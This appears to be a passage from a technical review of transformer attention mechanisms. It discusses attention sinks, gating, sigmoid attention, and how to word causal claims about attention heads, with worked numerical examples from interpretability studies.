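| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| One per output coordinate | 0.12 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
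| One per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Shared between heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| On the values instead of the output | 0.22 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

In the last row, the gate can't close and the sink remains almost intact, as we would expect if sinks serve to reduce a head's output. This gate still improved perplexity, so some of the benefit of gating is unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute that part to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as a single linear map. A gate between them makes the map nonlinear, so the head can compute more complicated functions.

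Extra parameters don't explain the improvement. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and produces most of the improvement, while 16 extra ungated heads per layer add 201 million parameters and lower perplexity only to 5.95.

The long-context results need careful reading. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended both to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model encodes position. They tested them on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks:

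| Length of text | Ungated | Gated | Ungated, after extension | Gated, after extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | | | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models performed about equally well at 32,000 tokens. Afterwards the ungated model did much worse even at that length, so the gated model's main advantage was that its performance fell less with the extension. Qiu and colleagues suggest that YaRN disrupts the sinks the ungated model relies on, but they don't test this. A gate can't directly counter dilution, since it scales every token's contribution in a head equally.

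Fu and colleagues offer another explanation for better performance on long texts. When the first token serves as a sink, queries must stay close to its key and other keys must stay far from that key, which leaves less room to distinguish between ordinary tokens. Two-dimensional plots of queries and keys from several models fit this explanation, but the models differ in many other ways, and the plots can hide differences in the remaining dimensions.

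The gates that Sun and colleagues tested also removed most sinks, and they cut the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200. Sinks remained in 41 percent of heads when the gate received only the token's position, and in 31 percent when it received only the token's original embedding. The gate evidently has to respond to context, as a sink's weight does.

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect in models with about one million parameters. Gating reduced average attention on the first token from 32 to 26 percent, but three ungated runs that differed only in random seed ranged from 9 to 46 percent. The gates averaged 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, so they were mostly open. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' result for a gate that couldn't fall below 0.5. Adding a gate doesn't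 remove the sink unless the model also learns to close the gate.

### What sigmoid attention needs to train well

Early attempts at sigmoid attention often performed worse than softmax. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli et al., 2024) traced the problem to very large attention outputs at the start of training. If every score is near zero, the sigmoid gives every token a weight of about 0.5. With 4,096 tokens, the head then outputs about 2,048 times the average value vector, whereas softmax would output the average.

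Their main remedy is to set $b$ to about $-\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The weight becomes

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + n}$$

When all scores are zero, each weight is $1/(n+1)$, so the weights initially sum to nearly one. Training can then raise or lower the sum. The formula resembles softmax with $n$ imaginary competitors with fixed scores.

Language models can also use ALiBi, which lowers a key's score in proportion to its distance from the query, or an extra normalization layer. Image models mostly did well without the bias but needed LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors. With suitable adjustments, sigmoid attention matched softmax on language, image and speech tasks. It was also faster because it doesn't compute a total for each query. During inference, the attention step ran about 17 percent faster and whole models about 8 percent faster.

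*Better Models, Faster Training* (2026) later found that sigmoid attention was more stable than softmax attention in models trained on data from single cells. In a deliberately harsh test with more than 8,000 tokens per input, the softmax model learned normally at first but failed after roughly 55,000 steps. The largest score in its first layer grew from about 20 to 230 million. An otherwise identical sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps. The result is promising, but a stress test on biological data doesn't show that sigmoid attention would be more stable in a large language model with ordinary training settings.

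Some evidence also suggests that a shared scale is useful even without a fixed total. In models of about 300 million parameters, *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) replaces the softmax denominator with either a gate or a normalization of the output vector. The normalized version closely matched softmax's loss, while the gated version did slightly worse. Normalization brings back a form of competition, because a larger contribution from one token increases the vector's length, and dividing by that length shrinks the contributions of the others. However, the difference in loss was small, and the models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time.

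### What current open models use

OpenAI itself describes the learned sink in gpt-oss, but the other descriptions here are second-hand. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned number in each head's softmax denominator. Fu and colleagues place DeepSeek-V4 in the same group, and they list Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 among models with output gates.

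A model with a learned sink may still use the first token as a sink too. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention to the first token in gpt-oss-20b rises and falls from layer to layer. This may be because half the layers can read only the most recent 128 tokens, which excludes the first token in longer texts. The learned sink has no value vector, so it can reduce a head's output but can't add a constant to it. The paper hypothesizes that the model still uses the first token to add that constant. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, report no sink on the first token in the learned-sink models they plotted.

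According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 24 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 use gated softmax attention and the other 69 use linear attention. A linear attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of computing a softmax over earlier tokens. It adds each new token's key and value to this summary and lets older content fade.

In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues built, a token's contribution depends on its own key and value, the query, and how much it has faded since it was written. Tokens do not share a fixed total. The real Kimi layers also erase part of the summary before writing to it, so a later token can overwrite an earlier one with a similar key. A token's contribution in these layers therefore still depends on other tokens, but mainly on later ones with similar keys.

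Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps the 69 linear layers and changes the other 24. In those 24, a learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the head attends only to them. In a text longer than 2,048 tokens, tokens therefore also compete for selection. A higher selection score for one token can push another out, and the excluded token's attention weight then falls to zero instead of shrinking in proportion.

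None of these models replaces softmax with sigmoid or ReLU attention. Developers have mostly given heads a better way to output nothing, which solves the problem of attention sinks, but the remaining tokens still compete for attention weight.

### Would ablations be easier to interpret?

Within a single head with a learned sink, masking a key and zeroing it differ by $a_j c_j$, where $c_j$ includes the sink as a competitor with a value of zero. With an output gate, the difference is $g\,a_j c_j$, and with sigmoid attention there is no difference. Zeroing a key also keeps a sigmoid head, unlike a softmax head, close to its normal range, because any sigmoid weight can be near zero whatever the other weights are.

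The formulas don't show how large these differences are in trained models or how later heads will respond to them. The difference is large in the gated three-key head because B's value is far from zero and B is A's only competitor. In a real gated head with hundreds of competitors, their values might largely cancel. Qiu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues compare mechanisms by perplexity, attention sinks and activations, and these measurements don't answer either question.

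A direct test would start with models that differ only in their attention mechanism. Fu and colleagues came close to this by training models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with ordinary softmax, a learned sink and an output gate. The test would also need a sigmoid version and several random seeds for each mechanism, given how much Rizwan and colleagues' ungated runs varied.

The next step would be to find heads that perform the same function in every model, such as attending to the previous token. In each head, the experimenter would remove the same key once by masking and once by zeroing, and record the change in the other weights and in the head's output. The keys compared would need to contribute about equally at first, since removing a key with more weight frees more attention.

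The experimenter would then measure how the attention weights and outputs of later heads change, and repeat this with later attention frozen. Later heads would probably change even in the sigmoid model, because they read the altered residual stream and normalization still rescales it. If they changed as much as in the softmax models, most of the dependence between heads must come from sources other than the fixed sum of the attention weights. A much smaller change would suggest that softmax amplifies the disturbance by turning a change in one score into a change in every weight.

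## Whether a head's causal role can be stated without its competitors

Researchers often describe an attention head in a few words, such as "copies the earlier name". These descriptions mention the tokens the head attends to but not the tokens that compete with them. According to one argument, such descriptions must be incomplete because a head's causal role consists of what would happen if someone intervened on it, and that depends on which other keys are in the softmax. On this view, nobody can state the role without mentioning those keys.

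The argument looks strong when applied to the three-key head, because the effect of masking token B depends on A's value. With A's value at 1, masking B raises the output by about 0.23, which suggests that B's role is to lower the output. If A's value were −8, the output would start at −2.60 and masking B would lower it by about 0.07, even though B's score, weight and value would be the same. Masking B has the same effect as replacing its value of −2 with the competitor mean, which is 0.33 in the first case and −2.67 in the second, so the effect changes sign when A's value passes −6.

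Zeroing B avoids this reversal because it raises the output by 0.2 whatever A's value is. But that amount depends on B's attention weight, and therefore on the competitors' scores. If the sink's exponential were 96 instead of 6, zeroing B would raise the output by only 0.02.

The last step of the argument is its weak point, because an effect can depend on something that a description of the role doesn't need to mention. Suppose a bidder at an auction will pay up to $500 for any clock made before 1800. Whether the bidder gets a particular clock depends on who else bids, but we can state the bidder's rule without knowing that.

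### Scoring and copying

Perhaps a head's role is likewise a rule rather than an effect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, divided each head into one rule for scoring keys and another for copying information:

$$s_j = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad h = \sum_j a_j W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_j$ are the vectors at the current position and at key $j$, and $h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices, and $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices. The first formula leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$ and any rotary position encoding. Elhage and colleagues call the scoring part the QK circuit and the copying part the OV circuit.

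In a one-layer model without feed-forward blocks, these circuits become two large tables of tokens. One gives the score of every earlier token for every current token, and the other gives the effect of attending to each earlier token on the logit of every possible next token. Some of a head's mistakes can be predicted from these tables. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head then promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

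The copying rule is independent of the competitors because, for a given attention weight, a token's effect on the head's output depends only on that token. But the weight itself depends on every token the head can read, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge.

The scoring rule depends on the competing tokens. Subtracting 1.10 from every score leaves the weights unchanged, so token A's score of 1.10 means nothing by itself, unlike the bidder's $500, which has a value outside the auction. "Gives names a high score" has to mean "scores names above other tokens". For the same reason, Elhage and colleagues note that scores aren't comparable between queries. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) make the same point about different heads in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and standardise each head's numbers before comparing them. With sigmoid attention or a learned sink, a score can be compared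 with a fixed threshold, so it has a meaning without reference to the other keys.

### Explaining a score

In deeper models, the vectors that reach a head mix information from many earlier components, so a table of tokens can't capture the scoring rule. Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution for these models. They train sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector as a sum of a few features of different strengths, and then multiply out the score:

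$$s_j \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m\,g_n\,(d_m^\top W_{QK}\,d_n)$$

Feature $m$ has direction $d_m$ and strength $f_m$ at the query's position, and feature $n$ has direction $d_n$ and strength $g_n$ at the key's position. Each term is the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. Further terms cover biases and whatever the autoencoders miss.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pair contributed separately to the attention scores behind this completion. One kind matched a "Mary" feature at the query with a "token after Mary" feature at the key. The other matched features for an aunt's or uncle's name at both positions.

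Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attribution doesn't directly explain the attention weights, because positions compete. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may need to know why it didn't attend to others. The method can be applied to every position, but finding the important inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection. A pair of features that raises every key's score equally would also look important, even though it doesn't affect the weights.

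*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing effects on the weight instead of the score. Its method, ACC++, removes contributions from earlier components, recomputes the whole softmax after each removal, and stops when the chosen weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version used a linear approximation based on scores. On the task with two names, ACC++ reduced the average number of components in the traced circuit from 205 to 85 in GPT-2 Small and from 688 to 87 in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also divides contributions more finely, so recomputing the softmax may not account for the whole reduction.

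### Rules that name other tokens

Even a short scoring and copying rule may have to mention a competitor. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that predict when features in the outputs of GPT-2 Small's heads become active. One feature seemed to mark the ends of web addresses, becoming active at "com" after an earlier "://". But if "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature, so the rule needs an exception for "twitter".

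Friedman and colleagues looked for such distractors by searching for keys that score higher than the intended key for the same query but reduce the output feature's activation. Most of the features they checked had at least one. Between 5 and 25 percent of the texts that matched a rule also contained its distractor. Adding one to four copies of the distractor to the start of a text progressively weakened the feature, though any added word would take some attention away from the intended key.

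Competition also lets a head count repeated tokens. Another feature tended to become more active when the word "games" appeared several times. In the three-key head, one, two and three copies of token A together receive 0.30, 0.46 and 0.56 of the attention. Without other keys, the copies' combined weight would be 1 regardless of how many there were.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A above B. They don't know how often heads do this, because they have studied one query and one key at a time, which would not reveal such a rule.

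One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to depend on competition in a similar way. The test used 185 sentences, each of which lists five cities and states that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities.

The head's queries and keys suggest that it finds the odd one out by lowering the scores of the cities that belong to the country, which leaves more attention for the one that doesn't. Relative to the average country and city, a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities, with a mean cosine similarity of −0.47, while its similarity to foreign cities' keys is about zero. With sigmoid attention, the same scores would reduce attention to the matching cities without increasing attention to the foreign one. Luger and colleagues think lowering the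 matching cities' scores is only part of what the head does.

The rule reply defeats the argument as stated, because the full scoring and copying rules apply to any set of competitors without listing them. The reply doesn't work for short descriptions. For example, "attends to the foreign city" is true of this head only because of the other cities in the sentence.

### Effects over a range of texts

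A researcher who wants to report effects rather than rules can limit the claim to a range of texts. In a drug trial, researchers can report an average effect on adults with high blood pressure without listing what each patient ate. Similarly, a researcher could report B's average effect over news articles of up to 1,000 tokens. The competitors still matter, but the choice of texts specifies them indirectly.

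An average effect can have the opposite sign from the effect in some texts. Suppose A's value is 1 in nine texts out of ten and −8 in the tenth. Masking B then raises the output by 0.20 on average but lowers it in a tenth of the texts. The researcher should therefore report how much the effect varies and how often its sign changes.

An average describes some heads better than others. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares heads with their average behaviour over a large body of text. Some barely deviate from it because they always attend to the current token. Others process context through unusual attention, which an average would mostly miss.

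The range also can't be too broad, because a claim about "the two-name task" may average over several different mechanisms. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's circuits for this task differ greatly depending on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's are more sensitive to small changes in wording.

Generalising from a narrow range of inputs can also mislead researchers. Kamath and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues examined it on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, such as the label in a sentiment classification task.

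Examples don't always reveal where a range ends, either. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, strong attention stopped after 1986.

### Units other than the head

A single head may be the wrong unit to assign a role to. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors. Theory specifies how a model should update its predictions about each factor, but this constrains only the heads' combined contribution. A head might specialise in one factor, share it with other heads, or contribute to several.

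Suppose the heads together must add 0.3 times a token's content to the residual stream. One head could supply all of it, or one could supply 0.5 and another −0.2. In the second case, neither head's contribution matches the required total. The paper proposes a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines attention weights with what each head copies. This measure can recover the predicted computation even when the individual attention patterns look uninterpretable.

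Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion earlier by studying nested brackets. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, they prove that under certain assumptions a two-layer transformer can predict which bracket can close next using uniform attention, by making the contributions of matched brackets cancel. The models they trained reached at least 97 percent accuracy but typically did not show the pattern one might expect, in which a head attends to the last unmatched open bracket. If a model works by cancellation, the effect of attending to one bracket makes sense only together with the effect of attending to its partner.

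In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer in search of better units. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the 12 heads in a layer with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at each position. Each unit writes along a single direction, so its copying rule is simple. About a quarter of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One unit, which continues repeated phrases specifically when the next word is "you", was split almost equally between two heads.

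Researchers disagree about how common such sharing is. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement layer in which each feature could draw on several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the layer usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They treat this as moderate evidence that models spread single functions over several heads. But Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, know of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together. The unit for "you" probably wouldn't qualify, because each of the two heads it draws on recognisably continues repeated phrases on its own.

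Bushnaq and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence that heads can share a mechanism. They split the parameters of a 67-million-parameter model into small components, many of which span several heads. Removing one query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of its layer that had attended to them strongly. No other query component in the layer had a visible effect when removed.

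All of these units are still subject to competition. For example, a key component that responds to punctuation contributes to scores in most heads of the same layer, but some heads attend to punctuation much further back than others. Bushnaq et al. suggest that competition with other contributions to the scores may explain the difference. The units in He et al. still use softmax, and they also compete with one another, because only the 64 with the largest activations are kept. Changing the unit can simplify what is copied, but the amount copied still depends on competitors.

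### Three hard cases

An attention sink is the hardest case for describing a head without its competitors, because the head copies almost nothing from it. Elhage and colleagues recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so that a diagram shows how much each token contributes. In the three-key head, this gives 0 for the sink, 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B. The sink disappears from the diagram, even though masking it more than doubles the head's output.

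If the weighted average of A's and B's values were zero, masking the sink would not change the head's output. We can state a rule for the sink, such as "scores the first token above ordinary tokens and copies nothing from it", but we can't state its effect without saying what it competes against.

Some heads, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, are idle until triggered, so their average effect over ordinary text would make them look unimportant. An if-else rule describes such a head much better and requires mentioning only one competitor, the start token, which receives most of the attention when the head is idle.

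The concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a more complicated case. Kamath and colleagues asked the model to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". With "yellow", the concordance heads carried information from "banana" to the colour word and activated a feature for plausible properties. With "red", the discordance heads activated a feature for discordant statements.

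QK attribution explained the difference by showing that pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing it with "red" did the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which suggests that they check for matches in general, not just in colour.

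A concordance head is well described as one that "attends to a token whose properties match, and marks the statement as plausible." This description mentions no competitors, but it doesn't cover what happens when the properties don't match. The attention that leaves "banana" has to go to another token, and the effect on the output depends on what the head copies from that token.

The description also does not establish how much one head matters to the answer. Scaling a single head's output could change the answer, but the scaled output may be outside the head's normal range. Changing "no" to "yes" through the concordance heads also took stronger steering than changing "yes" to "no" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to be right. If so, each head has its own scoring rule,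 but its effect on the answer depends on the other heads.

### Wording a claim about a head

A claim can cover these cases if it specifies how the head scores keys, what it copies, which competitors it assumes and which intervention the researcher used. It might take this form:

> For queries of type Q, this head scores keys of type K above competitors C and copies V from the keys it attends to. In texts with competitors C, intervention I changes the output by E.

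Induction heads are a good test because researchers understand them unusually well. In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, an earlier head records at each position what the previous token was. The induction head compares these records with the current token to find what followed an earlier occurrence of that token. It then makes the model more likely to predict the token it found. If there is no earlier occurrence, it attends to the start token and does almost nothing. Induction heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so their scoring rule doesn't depend on which words usually go together.

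Suppose such a head reads a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The exponential of the score is 400 for "Sally" and 90 for the start token, and all the other tokens together contribute 10. "Sally" then receives 0.80 of the attention. If the text had mentioned "Aunt Sally" twice, the two copies of "Sally" would share 0.89:

| Earlier mentions of "Aunt Sally" | Intervention on one "Sally" | Total attention to "Sally" before | After |
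|---|---|---|---|
| One | Mask | 0.80 | 0 |
| One | Zero | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two | Mask | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Two | Zero | 0.89 | 0.44 |

With two mentions, masking one copy has little effect because most of its attention goes to the other. A researcher who tested only such texts might conclude that the head hardly uses either copy. The claim therefore has to specify how many matches the text contains:

When the current token has appeared before, this head scores the token that followed the earlier occurrence above all others, including the start token. It makes the token it attends to more likely to come next. In texts with one match, where the start token receives most of the remaining attention, masking the match lowers the attention on the copied word from 0.80 to 0.

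Other induction heads need a different scoring rule but can keep the copying rule. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found one that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", and so predicts another line break. Its scores depend on whether the vowel sounds of the two words match, so Q and K would describe sounds at the ends of lines instead of identical tokens.
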